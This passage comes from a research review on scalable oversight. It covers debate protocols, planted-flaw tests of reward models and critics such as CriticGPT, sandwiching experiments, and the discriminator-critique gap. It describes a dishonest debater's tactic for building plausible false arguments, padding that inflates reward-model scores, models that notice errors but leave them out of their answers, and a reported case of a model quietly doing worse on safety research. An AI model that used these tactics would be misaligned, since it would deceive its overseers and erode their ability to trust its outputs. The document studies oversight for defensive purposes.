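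Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to recognize. Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for making such arguments. The dishonest debater picks an intermediate claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater assumes the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the argument is likely to rest on several false claims that all sound reasonable.

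An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. The debate over it then looks similar to the debate over a flawed argument, because in both, one side says that a flaw is unlikely, the other says that there must be one somewhere, and neither can point to it. In some of the physics debates, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about an individual step to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. In a test of a reward model, a debater could use the same tactic to defend a wrong verdict or overturn a correct one.

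Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward that grows with the estimator's error. The debaters repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach a final claim, which a person judges.

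Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the estimator can give the claim about each part a 99% chance of being true, which is probably off by 1 point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

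Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's average gain small using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument. An argument has stability $\rho$ if the conclusion's truth value changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each smaller claim's truth value changes with probability at most $\epsilon$.

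A chain of ten claims that must all be true has $\rho = 10$. If exactly one claim fails, and each is equally likely to fail, then each claim has only a 10% chance of failing, but the conclusion always fails. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho = 4$.

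The protocol rejects arguments that depend on many delicate steps, including true ones, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. It may also be impractical. The honest prover's guaranteed advantage is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ when the debate goes $d$ levels deep, which is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and three levels. The bound on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each additional claim it must consider at once. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which had relied on a different definition of stability.

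### Critiques that only sound good

In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan raised a problem that could occur even with short arguments. People might accidentally train a critic to write objections that sound good to them instead of objections that are true. With that critic's help, they would get better at finding objections of the same kind, and would train the next critic on those. Every round would look like progress, and the critics and judges would agree more and more.

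Leike agreed that the concern was valid and said that researchers could measure it. They could deliberately train a model to deceive people, then see whether the oversight process caught it, or how much work it took to get a deceptive model past the process. This would be a useful test, but it would cover only the kinds of deception that researchers know how to create. Filan's problem could also arise without deception, if the critics and the people came to share the same wrong idea of what counts as a good objection.

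Filan also suggested having experts check the results, for example by giving non-lawyers an AI assistant for legal questions and asking lawyers whether it had fooled the non-lawyers. Leike replied that experts make mistakes too, and that they often disagree about the tasks of most interest, such as AI alignment research. In preliminary experiments he mentioned, people who couldn't program used an assistant to look for problems in code but didn't know what to ask it. People therefore seem to need some of the knowledge a task requires before an assistant can help them with it.

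The danger is smaller when the answer to the last question doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. In the password example, the programmer looks up a version number, which a persuasive critic can't change. Questions about whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is promising may never reduce to anything so easy to check.

Looking up facts also can't help with an objection the critic never makes. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

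## Testing reward models and overseers with planted flaws

An evaluator can plant flaws in a model's outputs and measure how often critics and reward models miss them. Suppose a model has written a 2,000-line program that nobody has time to review. If a programmer changes one line so that the program deletes the wrong file, the new version is worse than the old one, however good or bad the old one was. The programmer then has a relative label for the pair without needing an absolute label for either version.

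If $y$ is the original answer to a prompt $x$ and $y'$ is the damaged version, the test measures how often the reward model gives $r(x,y) > r(x,y')$. Guessing would score 50%. Planting a flaw can be much easier than finding one. For example, anyone can change a digit in the middle of a long calculation, but finding the change may require redoing the calculation.

A reward model could do well on this test without detecting the planted errors, because editing can make a passage less fluent and the model might lower the score for that alone. The evaluator therefore also needs harmless edits for comparison. If planted errors lower the average score by 0.8 and harmless edits of the same length lower it by 0.7, most of the drop is not due to the errors.

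### Leike's randomized trial

In a February 2023 talk, Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, proposed using planted flaws to test people who work with an AI assistant. Leike credited William Saunders with the idea. The trial goes as follows:

1. Take a real request and a model's answer to it.
2. Plant a flaw that people will have trouble finding. A person can write it, with easily spotted flaws thrown out afterwards, or a model can.
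3. Choose the original or the flawed version at random and show the evaluator only that one.
4. Ask whether the answer has a flaw, and what it is.
5. Compare evaluators who have an assistant with evaluators who don't.

Showing both versions would make the task too easy, because the evaluator could just look for the line that differs. The undamaged versions are there to measure false alarms. Suppose a trial of two assistants had these results:

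| Help | Reports a flaw in damaged answers | Reports a flaw in originals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Assistant A | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Assistant B | 70% | 25% | 45 points |

A trial with only damaged answers would favor assistant A, which mostly makes people suspicious of everything. Some originals have flaws of their own, so not every report about an original is a false alarm. But random assignment makes those flaws about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups comes from the planted flaws. Someone has to check the reports about originals one by one to learn how many are false.

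The evaluator also has to name the flaw, because it can correctly reject a solution for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies have neglected this. They collected long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and had experts check them and mark specific errors. Researchers can use these marks to test whether an overseer finds the actual error or relies on a shortcut that may fail on harder questions.

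### Sandwiching

Another way to test assisted people is to have experts check their work. A sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a model whose knowledge of a task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from the experts, who judge the results at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version in which people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

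| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. However, no experts took part, because the datasets already had answer keys. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they knew which tactics were working. Real overseers of a superhuman model would not have this feedback. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well without the model. When the remaining participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

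Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a model that writes software, and an expert who takes no part in the work evaluates the result.

In the interview with Filan, Leike's objections to sandwiching included that experts make mistakes and that non-coders didn't know what to ask their assistant. He also pointed out that alignment researchers are few and their time is very expensive. A bigger problem than cost is that once the model surpasses the experts, nobody can check the non-experts' work. A planted-flaw trial instead checks their work against a record of what somebody changed. Sandwiching does, however, test people on mistakes that models actually make.

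### Misleading summaries and inserted bugs

When Saunders and colleagues tested whether AI critiques helped people evaluate summaries, they had to rule out that people were simply accepting bad critiques. They asked some labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and to write down the criticism that would expose it. Other labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% of the time with it (both ±5 points). The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so the assistance led people to real flaws without making them much less accurate, though they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

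OpenAI later used planted flaws to train and test a critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the edited code and were told to use only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

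Raters could check critiques against the explanations, and those who had them agreed with each other more often. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring errors, they preferred model-written critiques 63% of the time. Those errors came from answers where a person had already spotted a problem, which may have favored the human reviewers.

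The critics also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the inserted bug, but they were also more likely to contain a false claim. A test that counted only the bugs found would therefore have favored critics that list every possible problem. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions contained fewer invented bugs and caught about as many real ones.

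McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to a person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some people may have believed a problem it had invented.

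### Reward models on damaged answers

More recent experiments have tested reward models and judge models directly. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) hid false facts or harmful statements in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with about one insertion per 1,000 tokens. They paired each answer with a version that had similar but correct or harmless statements in the same places, so the reward model couldn't succeed just by noticing that something had been inserted. They made 7,200 such pairs.

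Huang and colleagues tested two models. GPT-4o, used as a judge, got worse at finding errors as answers got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. A Skywork reward model that outputs only a score was less affected by length but did best on errors near the end. They suggest that this is because the texts in its training pairs differed mostly in their later parts. Both models are now old, but the test showed where in an answer they were likely to miss errors, without needing a label for the quality of the whole answer.

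In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They had a language model write solutions to mathematics problems and then damage half of them by planting a plausible mistake, such as a flipped sign, in the middle. In a manual review of 200 damaged solutions, 98% kept the style of the original. All those that passed the review reached a wrong answer because of the planted mistake.

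Shihab and colleagues then made changes that should not affect whether a solution is correct. They restated steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or added words such as "clearly". For the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, restating steps raised the scores of 47.6% of solutions by more than 10%. Reordering steps reduced the correlation between another model's scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23.

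They explain how padding can raise a score when a reward model averages over steps. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the overall score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r).$$

Suppose a reward model averages its step scores, and a correct solution has four steps that each score 0.8. A planted error lowers one step to 0.4 and the average to 0.7, so the reward model passes the test. But if the damaged solution also contains four restatements that score 0.95 each, its average is 0.825, higher than the correct solution's. A policy in training could learn to add such padding, so it makes sense to test planted errors and harmless changes together as well as separately.

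*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) plants the error earlier, by changing a value in the source passages that a model uses to answer a question. If the model accepts the changed passage, it bases its answer on the false value. GPT-5.4, which is told about the change, records whether the answer adopted it. Three judge models, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then see the answer with the original passages and have to catch the error without being told what changed. Because nobody edits the answer, the judges can't rely on awkward wording around an edit.

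### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

At the 2023 talk, an audience member objected that evaluators might learn to recognize altered text instead of flaws. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, and added that an AI assistant might recognize answers in which an AI had been asked to plant a flaw. Harmless edits help with this, but they don't show whether a reward model that catches planted flaws also catches natural ones.

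There is some evidence that reward models catch fewer natural errors than planted ones. While building the factuality section of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared errors that models made on their own with errors they made when told to be subtly wrong. Reward models found the natural errors hardest to catch. Mistaken labels could explain some of the difference, since an answer is more likely to be actually wrong if the model was trying to get it wrong. The best overall reward model scored 98.4% on the Focus section, where the bad answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, and 77.6% on mathematics, where all the errors are natural. The two sections test different skills, so the gap is only suggestive.

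CriticGPT's results also looked weaker on natural errors. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment where people judged whether model-written programs would pass tests, without running the code. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". The experiment was noisy, so this doesn't show that the critic was useless. But the large improvement on inserted bugs was measured on the same kind of data that the critic was trained on.

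Making planted errors look more natural may not be enough to make them a good test. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained three small models on multiplication problems with artificial mistakes. These included 95% to 99% of the mistakes the models made themselves, but the training didn't teach the models to correct their own work. The study is only indirect evidence about tests because it examined training, but it shows that a model may respond differently to a planted error than to the same error when it makes it itself.

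The difference between planted and natural flaws matters most when an evaluator wants to estimate how many natural flaws remain. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the planted bugs in a set of programs, along with 30 natural bugs. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50, and the reviewers missed 20. If they are half as easy to find, there were about 100, and the reviewers missed 70. The trial measures only the detection rate for planted bugs, so it can't show which estimate is right.

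Leike prefers to have AI systems plant the flaws, because that gives "a more honest distribution" of the mistakes AI systems would make. Researchers could also train a model to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. That would be a good test against a policy that deliberately hides problems, but a policy's unintentional mistakes could still differ from the planted flaws.

### When damage improves the answer

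Leike says only that the altered version is "most likely worse". A change meant to introduce a bug might cancel out another bug, and a deleted sentence might have been wrong. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs have the wrong label, and the reward model ranks a share $q$ of all pairs correctly, regardless of whether their labels are right, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q).$$

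When $\varepsilon = 5\%$ of labels are wrong and the reward model is right on $q = 98\%$ of pairs, its measured accuracy is 93.2%. It appears to fail on the other 6.8% of pairs, but in most of these (4.9% of all pairs) it is right and the label is wrong. As the reward model improves, the evaluator's mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent failures.

These mistakes are likely when people misunderstand what makes an answer good. The programmers who had never heard of timing attacks could "damage" the insecure password check, which stops at the first wrong character, by making it always compare every character. They would think they had only made it slower, when they had also made it more secure. A superhuman reward model would prefer the new version and be marked wrong. The supposedly harmless edits used as controls can also introduce errors. In the experiment by Shihab and colleagues,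 three annotators found that 11.3% of the reordered solutions were no longer valid.

In the 2023 interview, Filan said the worry about critiques that only sound good also applied to models trained to tell originals from flawed versions. Leike replied that people can check why the flawed version is worse, which is much easier than finding the flaw. For a planted bug, they could run an input on which the original works and the damaged version crashes. Leike then conceded that the label marking one version as worse "is not truly ground truth", but thought people could still become very confident in it without making the flaw any easier to find.

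### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

Changing a digit can create an error that is very hard to find, but it is still a familiar kind of error. People can't plant a kind of flaw they have never thought of. For example, programmers who don't know about timing attacks wouldn't think to test a reward model by replacing a secure password check with one vulnerable to them, so a reward model that knew nothing about such attacks could get a perfect score on all their tests.

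An AI system might be better than the programmers at planting flaws. If they asked a model to make the secure version worse, it could introduce the early stop and explain how an attacker would exploit it. The programmers could check the explanation by measuring response times. The test would then include a flaw that none of them had known about, and they would have learned something about security.

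This works only if the model planting the flaws can create one that allows a timing attack, and if its explanation gives people something they can check. If it comes from the same base model as the reward model, both may miss the same flaws. Even when it plants a real flaw, the programmers may be unable to confirm that the change is harmful. If they keep the pair anyway, they are relying on the model's label. If they discard it, the test contains only flaws that they can understand once someone points them out.

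## The discriminator-critique gap

The discriminator-critique gap is how much better a model is at detecting flawed answers than at stating the flaws so that people can confirm them. A planted-flaw test measures how often a critic misses a flaw, but it doesn't show whether the model behind the critic was unable to detect the flaw or detected that something was wrong with the answer without stating what. In the second case, the model has information that people are missing.

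### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues introduced the measurement in their 2022 study of AI-written critiques. They compared three abilities:

- generation, or writing an answer to a question
- discrimination, or judging whether an answer contains a flaw, without saying what it is
- critique, or stating a specific flaw in words

A single model learned all three tasks together, so the knowledge it used to recognize flaws when judging should also have been available when it wrote critiques.

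The generator-discriminator gap is how much better a model judges answers than it writes them. If this gap is large, the model can improve its work by writing several answers and keeping the one it judges best. The discriminator-critique gap is how much better a model judges answers when it doesn't have to give reasons than when it does. People have this gap too. Most can tell a photo of a cat from a photo of a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain how.

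Saunders and colleagues also measured a generator-critique gap, which is how much people could improve on the model's average answer by relying on its critiques. If this gap is negative, the model can write good answers but can't explain what is wrong with some of the worse ones. Training on the judgments people make from these critiques would then favor answers that look good because the critiques missed their flaws, even when better answers are available.

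### Measurement by best-of-N selection

To compare the three abilities on one scale, the researchers had the model write N answers to the same question, chose one using each method of judging, and measured the quality of the chosen answers. The average quality of the answers before any selection measures generation. For discrimination, the model scores each answer directly, and the researchers choose the one with the highest score. For critique, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers choose the answer with the least severe confirmed flaw.

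The main results use N = 2. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are good. Both answers in a pair are good 36% of the time, and both are flawed 16% of the time. The choice matters only for the other 48%, the mixed pairs. If the discriminator picks the good answer in 90% of mixed pairs and the critiques lead people to it in 70%, the shares of good selections are

$$\text{discriminator: } 0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.90 = 79.2\%, \qquad \text{critiques: } 0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.70 = 69.6\%.$$

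The discriminator-critique gap is 9.6 percentage points. The generator-discriminator gap is 79.2 − 60 = 19.2 points.

The critic states real flaws less often than the 70% suggests, because people can also choose correctly by guessing. Suppose people never accept a critique of a good answer, and choose at random when they have confirmed no flaw in either answer. If the critic states a real flaw in a share $c$ of the flawed answers, people choose correctly in $c + (1-c)/2$ of the mixed pairs. That equals 70% when $c$ is 40%, so the critic fails to state a real flaw in 60% of flawed answers.

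The size of the gap also depends on how often the model writes good answers. If a share $g$ of the answers are good, and the two methods choose correctly in shares $a_D$ and $a_C$ of mixed pairs, the gap is

$$2g(1-g)(a_D - a_C).$$

With $g = 0.9$ and the same 90% and 70%, the gap is only 3.6 points. The gap may therefore shrink as models improve only because they write fewer flawed answers. Dividing the gap by the share of mixed pairs corrects for this, but an evaluator needs correct labels to know that share.

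Saunders and colleagues had good reasons to prefer selection to a simple count of correct judgments. Selection doesn't require a cutoff score that suits every model's answers. It also tests whether a model can choose between answers to the same question, whereas a model can raise its count of correct judgments by recognizing which questions are hard. Finally, a reward model trained on preferences can replace the discriminator without any change to the method.

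### The 2022 results

| Task | What the critique has to state | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing one topic in a text | A flaw that a person confirms | Positive |
| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle | A condition that the solution violates | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE, a reading test | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

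People judged the summaries, and programs judged the other tasks. On summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between their critiques and their ability to discriminate was about the same at every model size. On most of the other tasks, the gap may have narrowed as models grew, but on RACE it widened.

People who saw eight critiques of each summary chose better summaries than people who saw one, though apparently still not as well as the discriminator. However, using critiques to pick the best of eight summaries may have given worse results than using them to pick the best of four. The data were noisy, but one possible explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a bad summary whose flaws the critic can't describe.

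### How critiques can beat the discriminator

The gap can be negative in this experiment because a person or a program checks every critique, while the discriminator gets no such help. The model can suggest a flaw with low confidence, and the check will reject the suggestion if it is wrong. The model can therefore identify a real flaw in an answer without being able to tell reliably that the answer is flawed.

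Suppose a RACE item has two questions with four options each, and a flawed answer gets exactly one of them wrong. A critic that knows nothing picks the wrongly answered question half the time and then guesses its correct option a third of the time, so one critique in six is valid. In a mixed pair, this leads to the good answer

$$\frac16 + \frac56 \times \frac12 \approx 58\%$$

of the time, compared with 50% for a discriminator that knows nothing.

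Saunders and colleagues suggest replacing the checker with the model's own estimate of whether each critique is helpful. They suspect that critiques would then do worse than the discriminator on these tasks, but they didn't test this. They expect the advantage from guessing to be small for large models on hard tasks, where finding a flaw takes much more ability than confirming one.

Critiques can also outperform discrimination because a model can reason as it writes. A discriminator that has to answer immediately may misjudge a long sum that it could have checked digit by digit.

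Bad labels could also produce a negative gap. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on human labels wouldn't learn to look for it, but a critic trained to make objections that people can confirm might point it out. The negative gap would then be a sign that the discriminator was wrong.

### Right verdicts without the right reasons

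More recent studies mostly compare a model's verdict with the reasons it gives in the same response. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models check 888 expert-annotated, AI-written proofs in university-level mathematics for *AdvancedMathBench*. They scored the verdicts alone, then scored them again, counting a verdict as correct only if the reasons also matched the experts' analysis. Another model judged whether the reasons matched, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

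| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 18.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 14.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 9.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 points |

The average gap across all 11 models was 12.3 points. Some of it probably comes from a tendency to reject proofs whether or not they are valid, rather than from knowledge the models failed to express. GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of valid proofs, so it presumably also rejected some invalid ones without finding a real error. If it rejected the invalid proofs whose errors it missed at that same rate, then it recognized about 66% of invalid proofs, not the 73% it rejected, because $0.66 + 0.34 \times 0.211 \approx 0.73$. This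 reduces its gap from 18 points to about 11. The same correction reduces the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 to less than 1 point.

A correct verdict is easiest to guess when there are only two options. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write critiques of two responses before choosing one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Correct answers to mathematics problems very rarely came with invalid reasoning, presumably because a number is much harder to guess than which of two responses is better.

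The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the one a person had written. The best versions of this method were right more than 90% of the time on 49 examples that the researchers labeled by hand. The method would work less well for a superhuman reward model, because a valid objection that the human critique missed could count against the model.

The opposite mistake is to grade a critique by its verdict. *RealCritic* (2025) points out that CriticBench, an earlier benchmark, does this and accepts poor critiques as good ones. If every correct verdict counts as a good critique, the benchmark can't reveal a gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it critiques them.

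Models also sometimes notice a flaw while reasoning but leave it out of their answer. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text point out errors in their inputs. Across five models, errors were identified 19 percentage points more often in the reasoning than in the final response, and 46% of the problems found in the reasoning were missing from the response. The models found errors at similar rates but differed widely in how many they reported. In an example from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 noticed that a word problem gave conflicting amounts of yarn, then answered it without mentioning the conflict.

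An overseer who can read the reasoning would see these flaws, but models sometimes detect errors without mentioning them in their reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and found that the models could still reach the correct answer without mentioning the mistake. It also found a pattern in the models' activations associated with this silent correction. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed how well the models detected errors.

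### Leike's version with planted flaws

The 2022 method needs someone to decide which answers are good. In the 2023 interview with Filan, Leike described a version for tasks where nobody can judge the answers. Researchers train the model to tell original answers from copies with planted flaws, and record its accuracy. They then have the model write critiques of the flawed copies and count how often the critiques mention the planted flaw.

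Discriminator accuracy has to be converted into the share of flaws recognized before it can be compared with the critic's score, because a discriminator that guesses scores 50% while a critic that finds nothing scores 0%. If a discriminator recognizes a share $k$ of the flaws and guesses on the other pairs, its accuracy is $(1+k)/2$, so an accuracy of 90% means it recognizes 80% of the flaws. If the critic mentions 70% of them, the gap is 10 points, not the 20 that subtracting the raw scores would give.

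Saunders and colleagues had already run a similar comparison, using pairs of summaries in which one was honest and the other deliberately misleading. The model either scored each summary directly or wrote several critiques and relied on the one it estimated to be most helpful. Writing more critiques made it better at picking the honest summary, but the improvement seemed to level off and never reached the accuracy of direct scoring.

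Leike thinks that a small gap would be somewhat reassuring. The argument needs four premises:

1. If the model can detect a flaw, training it as a discriminator will bring this out.
2. The critic mentions nearly every planted flaw that the discriminator detects.
3. The critic is as likely to mention the flaws that matter in practice as the planted ones.
4. People can confirm a flaw once the critic has stated it.

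If all four hold, people will hear about nearly every problem the model can detect. If a reward model and its critic shared a base model, a low score would usually come with a reason people could check. If an answer got a high score and no valid critique, the base model would probably be unable to detect a flaw in it.

Leike's main example is a Trojan, malicious code that stays inactive until some condition triggers it. If a copy of the model hid a Trojan in a program, that copy could point it out, and a critic with the same abilities would presumably report it. But the copy can identify the Trojan because it planted it, while the critic has to find it by reading the code. Someone who multiplies two large prime numbers knows the factors of the result, but an equally able person who sees only the result may never find them. The argument therefore applies only to Trojans that the model could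 detect by reading the code, which may not include the best ones it could write.

### What a small gap can hide

A gap can be small because the model is bad at both tasks. If the discriminator recognizes 10% of the flaws and the critic mentions the same 10%, the gap is zero, but people don't hear about the other 90%. In the proof-checking results, Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest gap of the four models in the table, but it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap but rejected far more proofs for the right reasons, so a developer who chose the model with the smallest gap would have chosen the worse critic.

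The discriminator may also have learned what looks flawed to people, as Filan worried in the interview. In the password example, the programmers' labels would train it to prefer the insecure version, and a critic trained on their reactions would not learn to object to that version. The gap would then be zero even though both are wrong. Checking why each damaged version is worse, as Leike suggested, would improve the labels, but only for the kinds of flaws that someone has planted and explained.

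Discriminator training may also fail to extract what the model knows. Leike argued that it should succeed with enough data, because training can adjust every weight and so use any information in the model's activations. As a rough illustration, he imagined that a single neuron indicated whether code was bad. The number of examples needed to find that neuron would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. If there are a billion neurons and each of the others matches a label by chance half the time, 30 examples leave about one false candidate, and 40 almost certainly leave none.

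Leike said that models don't really work this way, and the estimate has other problems. A neuron that responds to clumsy editing could also match every label, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't rule it out. The estimate also assumes that the model has already worked out whether the code is bad. If that takes many steps of reasoning, no activation contains the answer until the model has gone through them. This may partly explain the negative gaps on addition and RACE, since the critiques seem to have used knowledge that the discriminator didn't. The checker's help could also explain those gaps.

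### When a large gap is misleading

The discriminator may rely on cues unrelated to any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that, on summaries, it might recognize a labeler's writing style and associate it with more mistakes. It could then choose the better answer without finding a flaw in the other. This would produce a large gap even if the critic had left nothing out.

The test with misleading summaries offers some evidence that style isn't the whole explanation. The same labeler wrote the honest and the misleading summary, so knowing who wrote them wouldn't have helped, yet the direct score still did better than the critiques. However, deliberately misleading writing may have its own style, and planted flaws can also leave stylistic traces.

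Some knowledge may be hard to put into words. A model might judge from thousands of similar cases that a research plan is likely to fail, without being able to name a faulty step. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that critiques don't help with problems like this, and that the gap could stay large even after a lot of work on critics. In that case the discriminator would be right, but people would have no stated reasons that they could check.

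Leike's version of the test probably misses such cases. The person or model that plants a flaw can usually describe it in a sentence, such as "this line deletes the wrong file". A critic could therefore mention every planted flaw but say nothing about problems that are harder to express. This is a reason to doubt the third premise even if the measured gap is zero.

### Training a critic to explain what it detects

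An experiment in the appendix of the August 2026 debate paper separately tested a critic's ability to judge solutions and its ability to convince a judge model. Kenton and colleagues kept the mathematics solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed and trained only the critic, with rewards based on the correct answers. In one version, the critic earned a reward for classifying a solution correctly, and in the other, it earned a reward when the judge model reached the correct verdict after reading its argument.

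The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems outside the training set. This supports the premise that training can bring out an ability to detect errors, at least when the labels are correct. The critic also learned to convince the judge, but slowly, even though misleading the judge could not increase its reward.

The two rewards measure different things, so the results don't give a gap in percentage points. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its first assessment. They didn't examine the critiques in detail. If valid arguments don't change the judge's verdicts, even a perfect critic will appear to have a large gap, so the measurement depends on the judge as well as the critic.

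Rewarding only correct verdicts can make a model's reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) divided people's explanations of their preferences into separate reasons and measured how many of these a judge model also gave. In one case, a user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the human expert took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the correct response, but o3 compared the length of the ads with the limit, while o3-mini cited the response's claim to be under 100 characters and praised its emojis.

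The best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons, though a perfect score wasn't always possible because models could list only five reasons per comparison and people gave three to seven. Training one model on verdicts alone lowered its match rate from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the model for both the right verdict and matching reasons raised the match rate to 37.2%. This also improved verdicts, with a 30-billion-parameter model reaching 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone.

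Training a critic only to be useful has a different weakness. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two models, an actor that solves mathematics problems and a critic that assesses each solution and suggests changes before the actor revises it. Rewarding the critic when the revised answer was correct made it too cautious. It encouraged the actor to keep its first answer, which protected correct solutions but left many mistakes in place.

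Xi and colleagues then tried a reward of 1 when the actor corrected a wrong answer and 0.2 when it kept a right one. This made the critic too aggressive, probably because a correction earned five times as much. If a revision is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, the critic expects more reward from urging a change unless it is more than 83% sure that the answer is right, since $0.2 \times 0.83 \approx 1 \times 0.17$. With each of these rewards, the critic got better at recognizing either correct or incorrect solutions, but worse at recognizing the other kind.

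To solve this, they first trained the critic to judge answers, then added the reward for correct revisions while still rewarding correct judgments. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems. Without a critic, the actor got 36.9% right.

| Training of the critic | Solutions judged correctly | Revised answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
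| Rewards based only on revisions (the CTRL method) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Judging first, then judging and revisions | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The researchers also tested the critics with a program that revealed whether the original answer was right, so a critic only had to give useful feedback. The actor reached 53.3% with the critic that had learned to judge and 50.2% with the CTRL critic. Learning to judge had apparently improved the feedback too, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the two abilities aren't entirely independent. But "useful" here means only that the actor's next answer was correct. The experiment didn't test whether a person could use the critique to confirm the flaw, and both kinds of reward required the correct answers.

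## Natural-language explanations and when they justify trust

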